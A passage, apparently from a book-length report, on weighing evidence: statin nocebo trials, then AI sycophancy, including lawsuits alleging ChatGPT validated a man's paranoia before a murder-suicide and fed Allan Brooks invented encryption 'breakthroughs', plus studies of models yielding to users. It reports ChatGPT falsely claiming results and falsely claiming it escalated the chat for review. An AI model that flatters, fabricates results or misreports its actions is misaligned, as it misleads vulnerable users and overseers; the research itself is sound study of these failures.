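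If an assistant had answered both claims with "there is no evidence", a user who had seen her cycle change would have had reason to distrust the answer about her period. She might then have distrusted the answer about fertility too. Lee and colleagues believe that this happened, and that dismissive experts made people more afraid. They didn't measure it, but it is plausible. In the spring of 2021, a better answer would have been that trial participants hadn't been asked about their periods, that a short disturbance was possible, and that this was no sign of infertility.

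Agreeing too quickly is also dangerous, because bleeding after menopause can be an early sign of cancer. If a doctor doesn't know that a vaccine might cause bleeding, the patient may have a painful biopsy that she didn't need. But if she and her assistant attribute the bleeding to the vaccine, she may not get examined at all, even though it could have another cause. The European agency continued to advise anyone who bleeds after menopause to see a doctor, even while it accepted that the vaccines might cause heavy bleeding.

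### Twenty thousand truthful reports

The claim that statins cause muscle pain is convincing partly because so many people report it. Suppose a million people start taking a tablet this month, and 2% of people their age develop a new muscle ache each month. Even if the tablet has no effect, 20,000 of them can truthfully say they started it and began to ache. The other 980,000 have no new ache to write about. If one in twenty of those with an ache writes about it online, a newcomer who looks up the tablet will find a thousand stories like her own.

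Now suppose the tablet does cause aches in another 0.1% of users, or 1,000 people. Then 21,000 users have aches, and the tablet is the cause for one in 21 of them. Nobody could detect this from the reports alone without knowing that the usual rate was 2.0% and not 2.1%.

Twenty thousand such reports are much less convincing than nine independent Dutchmen's reports of ice, because nearly all the statin users would have reported the same aches on a harmless tablet. To learn whether statins cause the aches, researchers need to count aches among similar people who aren't taking them.

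Even that is not enough if people's expectations affect how they feel. The nocebo effect is harm caused by expecting a treatment to do harm. According to *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity*, researchers coined the term in 1961 to explain why people in trials had side effects from placebos, which are tablets with no active ingredient. A fair comparison therefore needs people who take a placebo without knowing it.

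### Sixty people and twelve bottles

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports such a comparison, made in a British trial called SAMSON. The trial recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms and didn't intend to take them again. Most had tried at least two statins, and muscle ache was the most common complaint.

Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained atorvastatin, a common statin, at 20 milligrams a day, four contained identical-looking placebos, and four were empty. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets were which. Every day the participants scored their symptoms on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. If their symptoms became unbearable, they could stop taking that month's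 tablets and start again with the next bottle. The researchers estimated what the scores would have been without the early stop, so that stopping didn't make the symptoms look milder than they were.

The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. From these the researchers calculated a nocebo ratio, the share of the extra symptoms on the statin that also appeared on the placebo:

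nocebo ratio = (15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 / 8.3 ≈ 0.9

So about 90% of the increase in symptom scores on statins came from the act of taking a tablet. The remaining 0.9-point difference between statin and placebo could have been due to chance.

The months with empty bottles helped the researchers tell whether the placebo was causing symptoms or the participants would have ached anyway. The statin and placebo months had similar scores, which alone would have fit either explanation. Individual records show that both happen. One participant had strong symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Another, who had previously given up two statins, had almost none. A third felt equally bad on the statin and the placebo.

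Patients usually test whether a drug is causing their symptoms by stopping it and seeing whether they feel better. Many guidelines recommend this, and the scales doctors use to judge whether a drug caused an event often count improvement after stopping as evidence that it did. In SAMSON, this test didn't distinguish the statin from the placebo. Symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when participants stopped the statin, and on 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo. The severity of the symptoms didn't distinguish them either. Twenty-six people had to stop a statin month early because they couldn't bear the symptoms, and 23 had to stop a placebo month early for the same reason.

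Outside a trial, the test is even less reliable, because people choose when to do it. They tend to stop the tablets when the pain is at its worst, when it would probably have eased anyway, and to restart them when they feel well and are likely to get worse. Howard and colleagues write that these informal experiments "replace uncertainty with confident, incorrect conclusions." Even an impressive report of "it went away when I stopped" had a likelihood ratio close to 1 in this group.

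The trial has weaknesses. It tested one statin at one dose, on people whose symptoms had begun within two weeks of starting, so it provides little evidence about pain that takes months to develop. Eleven of the 60 didn't finish. The researchers also had to change their main measure. They had planned to calculate a ratio for each person, but some participants had fewer symptoms on the statin than on nothing, which made their ratios meaningless. The original method gave an average of 2.2, with an uncertainty range of about −62 to 67. An independent statistician advised pooling the scores before calculating the ratio. Changing a measure after a trial has begun is normally suspicious, but the three average scores don't depend on that change and support the same conclusion.

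StatinWISE, another trial of this kind, randomised 200 people who had stopped statins or were thinking of stopping. Participants' average muscle symptom score was 1.68 out of 10 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo, according to *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*.

### One report in fifteen

SAMSON was too small to detect a side effect that is real but uncommon. Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022) looked for one in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* by combining the individual records of 123,940 people from 19 large trials that compared a statin with a placebo. Over about four years, 27.1% of those on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of those on placebo.

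Nearly all of the difference arose in the first year, when reports were 7% more frequent on a statin. Of every 107 reports among people taking the drug, 100 would have occurred without it, so the drug caused about one in 15. At high doses it caused about one in 10. After the first year there was no clear excess, except perhaps at high doses.

This agrees well with SAMSON, though the two measure different things. In SAMSON, the average statin score of 16.3 consisted of 8.0 points of symptoms that participants had even without tablets, 7.4 that came from taking a tablet, and 0.9 (about 6% of the total) that might have come from the drug. The pooled trials can't separate the first two parts because everybody in them took a tablet.

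Critics had argued that trials understate the side effects of statins because published reports may omit adverse events, some trials began with a run-in period that could have weeded out people who react badly, and seriously ill patients often can't take part. Reith and colleagues obtained the trials' original records so that they didn't have to rely on the published reports. They found no sign that run-in periods had hidden an effect, and saw similar results in trials that recruited only people with diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease. All the trials excluded people who had already had a serious reaction to a statin, but most had finished recruiting before statins were in common use, so few people could have had such a reaction.

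Methods of asking about muscle pain varied widely between the trials. In some, only 1% of participants reported any in the first year, and in others 60% did. The drug should account for a smaller share of the reports in trials that recorded every minor ache. Reith and colleagues expected this pattern too, but didn't find it and can't fully explain why.

One trial, STOMP, gives a much higher figure. It was designed to study how statins affect muscles, and it ran for six months, which was too short for the pooled analysis. *Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain* reports that 9.4% of people on a high dose of atorvastatin had muscle pain, against 4.6% on placebo. On those numbers the drug caused about half of the muscle pain in the atorvastatin group, though the trial found no sign of muscle damage. The pooled trials are far larger and deserve more weight, but their figure of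 one in 15 is an average over many kinds of ache and many ways of asking about them, and the share may be higher for some patients.

### When the drug was the cause

Some people who blame a statin for their muscle pain are right. In rare cases the drug causes myopathy, a muscle disease that usually shows up in blood tests as a large rise in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. In the pooled trials, 0.08% of people on a statin had a diagnosis of myopathy, compared with 0.04% on placebo. In the first year, the statin caused about two-thirds of the myopathy cases among people who took it.

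A patient with myopathy in the first months of treatment is therefore more likely than not right to blame the drug, while a patient with ordinary aches is probably wrong to. The two may describe their pain in the same words, but a blood test can distinguish them much better than any judgment of how convinced they sound.

The dose also matters. In a trial of simvastatin, another statin, myopathy was more than six times as common among people taking 80 milligrams a day as among those taking 20. The higher dose is no longer approved, but a good deal of published evidence supports someone who took it years ago and says it damaged her muscles.

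SAMSON may also have included people who reacted to the drug itself. Eight participants stopped only statin months early, while five stopped only placebo months. One participant had extreme symptoms at the start of two statin months but not another, and then withdrew. Another felt ill in both statin months but left before trying the placebo. These records are too short to show whether the statin caused the symptoms, but the trial's average result doesn't rule out a few such people. If two of the 60 participants had scored 27 points higher on the statin than on placebo, and the rest had felt no difference, the average gap would have been 0.9 points, the same as in the trial.

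### Whose word counts for what

The participants in SAMSON were right that they had pain. They also said that it began when they took the tablets and went away when they stopped, and on average the trial confirmed this, since their symptom scores roughly doubled in tablet months. Many of them were even right that the tablets made them ache. They were mistaken only in thinking that the statin in the tablets was responsible, and they had no way to find out, because pain caused by a drug feels the same as pain caused by expecting it.

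This makes "it's all in your head" a bad answer as well as a rude one. An assistant should accept the user's account of the pain but treat its cause as open, and ask when it began and which statin and dose she takes. It can tell her that people in blinded trials had much the same symptoms on dummy tablets, and that this doesn't mean they imagined them. It should also suggest that she speak to her doctor, who can order a blood test, before she stops taking the drug. Reith and colleagues estimate that if 1,000 people take a moderate dose for five years, the drug will cause an episode of muscle pain or weakness, usually mild, in about 11 of them. It will prevent major events such as heart attacks and strokes in about 25, or 50 if they already have vascular disease.

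An assistant can get this wrong without deferring to the user. Reith and colleagues complain that drug labels encourage the belief that statins often cause muscle pain, and registries and patient forums contain much that supports it. A model trained on all of these might tell a user that her aches are a common side effect because that claim appears most often in its training data. Its answer may then add to the expectation of pain that people already get from leaflets, news stories and friends' experiences. Earlier reports partly cause later ones, so a large number of reports is even weaker evidence than the coincidence arithmetic suggests.

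After the trial, a doctor and a nurse went through each participant's scores with them. Six months later, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including ten who had found some of the trial's tablets intolerable. Another 18 were still refusing statins because of side effects.

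## When ChatGPT accepted users' accounts of what they had seen and found

The patients in the SAMSON trial could check their beliefs about statins against their own scores. In 2025, two men told ChatGPT what they had seen or worked out, and it agreed with their conclusions even though they had almost no evidence. Stein-Erik Soelberg believed that people were plotting against him, and in August he killed his mother and himself. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in May believing that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Both cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker.

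### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived with her son, a 56-year-old former technology worker, in a house in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said he killed her there in early August and then killed himself (Fortune, 2025). He had a history of mental health struggles, according to The Independent.

The lawsuit that his mother's estate filed in December quotes some of his conversations with ChatGPT. Roth, a reporter for The Verge, describes passages in which ChatGPT suggested that his mother was "protecting" a printer in the house and was part of a surveillance campaign. ChatGPT also put the risk that he was deluded at "near zero".

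If the quotations are accurate, they show what ChatGPT wrote, but the estate's lawyers chose them, and a few messages can't show what the rest were like. The estate's claims about their effect are allegations. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case* quotes the central one, that ChatGPT "validated and magnified each new paranoid belief" and recast the people closest to him as enemies. People have acted on paranoid beliefs without a chatbot, so the messages alone don't establish whether Adams would have lived without them.

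Soelberg may well have described the printer accurately. But ordinary printers also flash and whirr, and people look after them. His observations were about as likely without a plot as with one, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. They gave ChatGPT no reason to raise the very low prior odds that a woman in her eighties was helping to spy on her son.

The "near zero" rating had even less support. ChatGPT's only evidence about his state of mind was what he typed, and a man with a delusion is as sincere as one who really is being watched. A psychiatrist would normally want to hear from a relative too, but the relative who saw him every day was the person he suspected.

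Wrongly agreeing with him was also far more dangerous than wrongly doubting him. If somebody had been spying on him, ChatGPT's doubt would have done him little harm, because he could still have gone to the police. But agreeing when nobody was spying on him could turn him against his mother, whom he lived with. ChatGPT could have accepted that he was frightened and had seen what he described, while telling him that none of it was evidence against his mother and urging him to talk to a doctor.

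Two lawsuits concern the deaths. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others in a California state court, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. Soelberg's estate filed a federal suit on December 29, as its lawyers announced in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide, according to Daily Journal (2026).

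OpenAI supported a petition to have one judge handle a group of state lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT, and the bank opposed it. A judge granted the petition on February 3, 2026, in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and paused twelve cases, including the bank's and Brooks's, until a trial judge was assigned. In the federal case, OpenAI argued that the suit was too similar to the one in state court, but the judge rejected this on April 13 and let the suit go ahead, as Courthouse News reported. Neither ruling addressed whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

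### Allan Brooks and "chronoarithmics"

Much more is publicly known about Brooks's case because he gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. According to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of the Times report, the conversation took 300 hours over 21 days, during which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

On May 6, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. Later he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) counts only 36 messages between the first question about pi and ChatGPT's announcement that Brooks had "pierced the veil". Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT named the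 resulting theory "chronoarithmics" and told him it could change the field.

Brooks, who had not finished high school and had no training in programming, kept asking for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs that were supposed to crack encryption. When they made little headway, it falsely claimed that they had succeeded. It then told him that he had endangered the world's digital security, and drafted warnings from him to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others.

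Brooks had seen programs run on his laptop, but he couldn't tell what they did. His only reason to think they had broken a code was that ChatGPT said so. When he reported the results, he was repeating ChatGPT's own claims, and it treated them as his achievement. On May 13 he asked whether the whole thing existed only inside the conversation. ChatGPT answered that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys", and cited his late nights of debugging as proof that the work was real. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which his lawyers filed, reproduces the message. The late nights were not evidence that his theory was right, because people also work late on theories that are wrong.

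The newspaper asked the mathematician Terence Tao to look at the formulas and programs, and he wasn't persuaded. He said that the text blurred precise technical terms with looser uses of the same words, and that language models asked to write verification code will often "just cheat".

Someone who has broken a code can usually prove it to a stranger in minutes. If the code relies on a very large number being hard to split into its two prime factors, for example, they can give the factors and anyone can multiply them to check. One cryptography expert did reply to Brooks and sent him puzzles to solve with the new theory, then stopped responding. The puzzles were a good test because the result didn't depend on what ChatGPT said.

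Nobody else answered. ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't replying because his findings were so serious, and that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable". But security professionals would probably ignore an email from an unknown recruiter who says he has broken modern encryption, so Brooks should have expected silence if the theory was worthless. ChatGPT treated the silence as evidence for the theory, much as it later treated the authentic look of a news story about Maduro as evidence against the story.

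On May 19, Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was in some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that his brother hadn't been there "for the whole process" and that Brooks was neither manic nor delusional. His brother probably couldn't judge the mathematics. But unlike ChatGPT, he had firsthand knowledge of whether Brooks was well, because he had just visited Brooks, who was sleeping badly and barely eating.

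Clinicians disagree about what happened to him. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat for the newspaper, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. They could both be right about what they saw, since Vasan read what he wrote in May and the therapist met him after it was over.

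### Fifty reality checks and a second opinion

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. In a sense he was being diligent, but he was asking a source that responded warmly to nearly everyone's ideas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's own safety tools over a stretch of more than 200 messages. The tools classified 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique.

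If ChatGPT told 98% of people with sound theories that they weren't crazy, and 97% of people with unsound ones, to use invented figures, each reassurance would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. Fifty independent reassurances would multiply the odds by about 1.7, so a theory that started with a one in a million chance of being sound would still have less than a one in 500,000 chance. The reassurances also weren't independent, because each followed from the flattering conversation before it.

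His friends' enthusiasm added little evidence for the same reason. Brooks sent screenshots to four of them, and they were excited about what ChatGPT had written, much as the followers in Goldman's example take their beliefs from their guru.

Google's Gemini gave him a different answer. DT Next attributes this to the fact that Gemini received the whole story in his first message, while ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece. To test how other models would respond midway through the story, the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked for the next reply. Both models confirmed his breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started.

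Milton's account of an earlier consultation complicates this explanation. A few days before the negative verdict, Brooks had put his theory to Gemini in leading terms. Gemini replied that if chronoarithmics were viable, his would be a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". That statement is true, but it is not evidence that chronoarithmics was viable. Brooks took it as encouragement, and ChatGPT agreed with it wholeheartedly.

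Having realised that his first question was leading, he started a new chat with Gemini on May 24. He described the framework as a hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was *wrong*. Gemini replied that the chance that the discovery was real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and suggested that the other chatbot was mirroring its user's excitement. Asking elsewhere helped, but he also had to ask a question to which "it's wrong" was a natural answer.

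Unlike Tao, Gemini hadn't examined the mathematics. It judged from a description and from how rarely such descriptions are true, which was enough for a claim this improbable. Brooks spent the next half hour passing each model's replies to the other until ChatGPT gave in.

ChatGPT's confession deserves some suspicion too. Once Brooks was angry and sure that he had been deceived, ChatGPT agreed as readily as it had agreed that he was a genius. It wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight", and sent him a "gaslighting log". It also told him, falsely, that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this claim was convincing enough to make Adler, who had spent four years at the company, ask OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained that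 ability.

This weakens one argument in the complaint. Brooks's lawyers cite ChatGPT's list of what he had been through, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies, as a sign that OpenAI knew about it. But the model could repeat what was in the conversation, so the list doesn't show that anyone at the company had read it. The lawyers have better evidence in Adler's finding that OpenAI already had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to anything that would stop it.

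OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts. It told Milton that his experience was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". When Milton's article appeared in March 2026, the company had not yet filed a defence.

### How examples that fit a guess raise confidence in it

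Brooks was unusually persistent, and ChatGPT invented results for him. But Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that an assistant can make people more confident in a mistake without stating anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already think.

The experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A participant sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two". In this experiment, the rule was only that all three numbers are even. If the assistant then offers 8, 10, 12, they fit both the guess and the true rule.

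A small version of the puzzle shows why the example 8, 10, 12 is persuasive. Suppose the numbers can only be even numbers from 2 to 20, with repeats allowed. Of the 1,000 possible triples, only 8 go up by two each time. If someone draws a triple at random from those the rule permits, the chance of drawing 8, 10, 12 is 1 in 8 under the participant's narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. The example is therefore 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, so a participant who reasons perfectly should become much more confident in that rule.

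But that calculation is correct only if the example was drawn at random. An assistant that picks triples to match the guess would produce 8, 10, 12 equally often whichever rule was true, so the correct ratio is 1. The participant is wrong only about how the assistant chose the example. A random draw would nearly always produce something like 14, 4, 10, which would immediately refute the narrow rule.

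Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Write *h* for a possible rule, *d₀* for the first example and *d₁* for the one the assistant supplies to fit the user's guess. If users choose their guesses in proportion to how probable they think each rule is, then across all users:

average of p(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*) = p(*h* | *d₀*)

Suppose ten users each start by giving the true rule a 10% probability. One guesses it and sees examples that support that guess, while the other nine guess wrong and see examples that support their wrong guesses. The average probability they give the true rule is still 10%, but each user is now more confident in their own guess. If they all continue long enough, one will be certain of the truth and nine will be certain of something false. If the examples were instead drawn at random from the true rule, all ten would eventually find it.

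To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play three rounds with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round the participants saw a triple, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The researchers instructed the chatbot differently for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
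|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction to agree, had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Its users grew slightly more confident, and about 6% found the rule. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so praise doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. People failed because they rarely saw an example that their guess ruled out.

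Some of the comparisons in the table are weaker than they look. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could have been due to chance, although the difference in confidence could not. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. A five-minute game is also very different from a theory that someone has held for three weeks. The large fall in confidence in the random group was mostly healthy, since their first guesses had usually been wrong. But 70% of them still didn't find the rule, so seeing examples that contradicted their guesses was evidently not enough for them.

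Brooks was worse off than anyone in the experiment, because ChatGPT reported successes to him that had never happened, whereas the ordinary chatbot's triples at least obeyed the true rule.

### Quarrels with only one witness

Many more people ask an assistant about quarrels than about surveillance or encryption. The user is then the only person in the conversation who saw what happened, and has a stake in who is judged to be right. If a user writes that her sister hung up on her "because she can't stand being wrong", the sister would probably give a different reason.

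Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how 11 models respond to users' own accounts of events. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

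The people on the forum had only the writer's account, as the models did, and they could still tell from it that the writer had behaved badly. Having only one side of the story therefore doesn't justify the models' answers. The forum's members may share some peculiar standards, but Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used judgments from other people.

The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is probably in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper reports that models did so 48% more on average. The models' rate would be about 58% if that were a relative increase and 87% if it were 48 percentage points. The chart labels each model's bar with its difference from the human 39%,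 which supports the percentage-point reading. The forum posts are charted the same way against a human rate of zero, from which a relative increase can't be calculated.

Cheng and colleagues then measured how this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. On a scale of 1 to 7, those with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

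The experiment had no neutral model for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people humbler, rather than from flattery, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show that every participant should have apologised, since nobody had heard the other person's side in the real conflicts. But the endorsing replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which was the thing most likely to be missing from the user's account.

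A colder tone would not have helped, because in the experiments with imagined conflicts, machine-like replies were as persuasive as friendly ones. Whether people thought the writer was a human or an AI also made no difference to their judgments. Participants often called the agreeable model "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more influenced by it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

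In late April 2025, just before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Milton writes that the update prioritised user satisfaction through more personalisation. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them in every reply, and Altman answered one of them on X: "Yeah it glazes too much. Will fix." OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", and within days said it had restored an earlier version with "more balanced behavior".

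The withdrawn update can't by itself explain what happened to Brooks, whose conversation began about a week after OpenAI promised to fix the problem. He says in his complaint that the rollback didn't help him. The way Claude and Gemini continued his conversation also suggests that several companies' models shared the tendency, and that the update had made it bad enough for people to notice.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the New York Times that models learn to flatter partly because humans rate their answers during training, and "users tend to like the models telling them that they're great". In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the adviser that gave them. A company that trains a model to earn good ratings will therefore reward it for endorsing one-sided accounts, even if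 nobody at the company wants that. The person rating an answer usually can't know that it was wrong, and other people in the account, such as the sister who hung up, don't get to rate it.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and said one of its aims was to reduce sycophancy. The company reports that later changes cut unsuitable responses to users in mental distress by 65 to 80%. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* gives some outside support. Researchers in New York and London tested several chatbots with an invented user who had symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the conversation down.

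Some users did not welcome the change. Before GPT-5 arrived, members of a Reddit group for people with AI partners held virtual funerals for the GPT-4o companions they expected to lose.

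## An experiment on whom models believe: users, experts and lookup tools

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported an influential early test of Helen Toner's explanation of flattery, that people give better ratings to models that agree with them. The researchers studied five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When they replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In this report, "unsupported yielding" means dropping a correct answer because a user objects without giving evidence.

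To see whether human ratings had encouraged such behavior, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the answer they preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people picked, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6%. Developers use such data to train a preference model, which scores answers roughly as a human rater would, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

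Even Sharma and colleagues thought approval was only part of the cause, because Claude 2 was sycophantic before its training on preference scores began. Later data weaken that explanation further. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In a dataset from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, so some raters were presumably rewarding correct answers rather than agreement. But voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, clearly favored agreement with users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

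Shapira and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call in-context updating. Models revise their answers based on information they receive during a conversation, including the user's opinion. On this view, factual sycophancy happens when a model gives that opinion too much weight. If factual sycophancy were only a tendency to please the user, the same opinion should have much less effect when it comes from somebody else.

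### The same wrong answer from different sources

The researchers tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering many academic subjects, and kept those that a model got right. They then added a sentence in favor of the wrong option that another model had picked as the most plausible.

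The sentence could come from the user ("I believe the answer is B") or from someone with no credentials, such as a friend. Other versions cited a professor, a standard textbook, or several independent sources that agreed. Some gave the source a track record of 20%, 50% or 90% correct on earlier questions. In another version, the model itself called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer.

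All of these sources influenced the models' answers, but experts, reference works and tools did so far more often than users, and a source's influence rose with its stated accuracy. When a user and a professor favored different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the professor's. Sycophancy may partly explain why users had more influence than the friend. Another possible reason is that the friend's opinion reaches the model only through the user, and Locke thought that a report loses force each time somebody passes it on.

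The findings on lookup tools are the most relevant to firsthand claims. When a user reported that the tool had returned an answer, most models shifted their answers nearly as much as when they had called the tool themselves. Most of these models apparently gave much more weight to "the tool returned B," which describes an event the user says they saw, than to "I believe the answer is B," which is an opinion. That is sensible if users usually report such events truthfully, but it also means that a made-up report can sway these models nearly as much as a real tool result.

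A model that followed the professor to a wrong answer may still have reasoned correctly. Suppose the model gives its own answer a 90% chance of being right and the tempting option 5%, so the odds are 18:1 in favor of its own answer. A source that is right 90% of the time then names the tempting option, and half of this source's mistakes fall on that option. The source would name the option with probability 0.9 if the option were right and 0.05 if the model's answer were right. This likelihood ratio of 18 brings the model to even odds. If the source were right half the time, with half its mistakes still falling on that option, the ratio would be only 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and the model should still prefer its own answer by 9:1. If the source were right one time in five, the ratio would be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and its support should make the model *less* inclined to pick the option.

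These figures are invented, and we can't tell from the experiment how sure each model was. But the figures show why we can't judge how badly a model reasons by counting the wrong answers it adopts. A model with good reason for its answer should rarely change it because of an average user's unsupported opinion, but it should sometimes defer to a reliable expert.

### When the user can't see the answer

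A model might tell the user something more agreeable without changing its own answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some prompts that the user would see the reply and could respond, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect either way.

That result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and gave them a side task with two choices. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while choosing SAFE always earned 0.4. These checks confirmed that the models could identify the audience and use that information when it mattered.

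This is good evidence against the idea that models work out who is watching and adjust their answers to that audience. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models learned to agree because agreement won approval during training. A model trained this way may simply agree, without considering its audience. In both sets of prompts, models were also told that only correctness would count towards the score, which may have reduced any attempt to please.

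### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5

For another comparison, the researchers added questions that a model had first answered wrongly and had the user or the credible source suggest the *right* answer. These made up half of the set:

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks preferable when judged only on users' suggestions, but it rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources (experts, textbooks and tools). It accepted 27% of these sources' suggestions, which would amount to only 54% of the correct ones even if every suggestion it accepted had been correct. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' wrong answers and at least 56% of the users' wrong answers. Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between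 users and credible sources than Opus 5 did, but it gave way too often to both.

The two rates also fell together when the researchers instructed a model not to be sycophantic, a cost that training remedies may share.

A low rate of changed answers can have two causes, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain. The model may give the suggestion little weight, or it may have been very sure of its own answer to begin with. They separate the two with logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options:

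gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If two models both receive a push of 2, one with a gap of 1 changes its answer and one with a gap of 5 doesn't. Opus 5 may therefore be less sceptical than its scores suggest and simply start with larger gaps. This would make it more likely to keep a correct answer when given bad advice, but also to keep a wrong answer when given good advice.

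### Setting a thousand weights to zero

If deferring to users is part of a general habit of updating, the same parts of a model should support both. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by switching off some of their billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts to shape a model's behavior.

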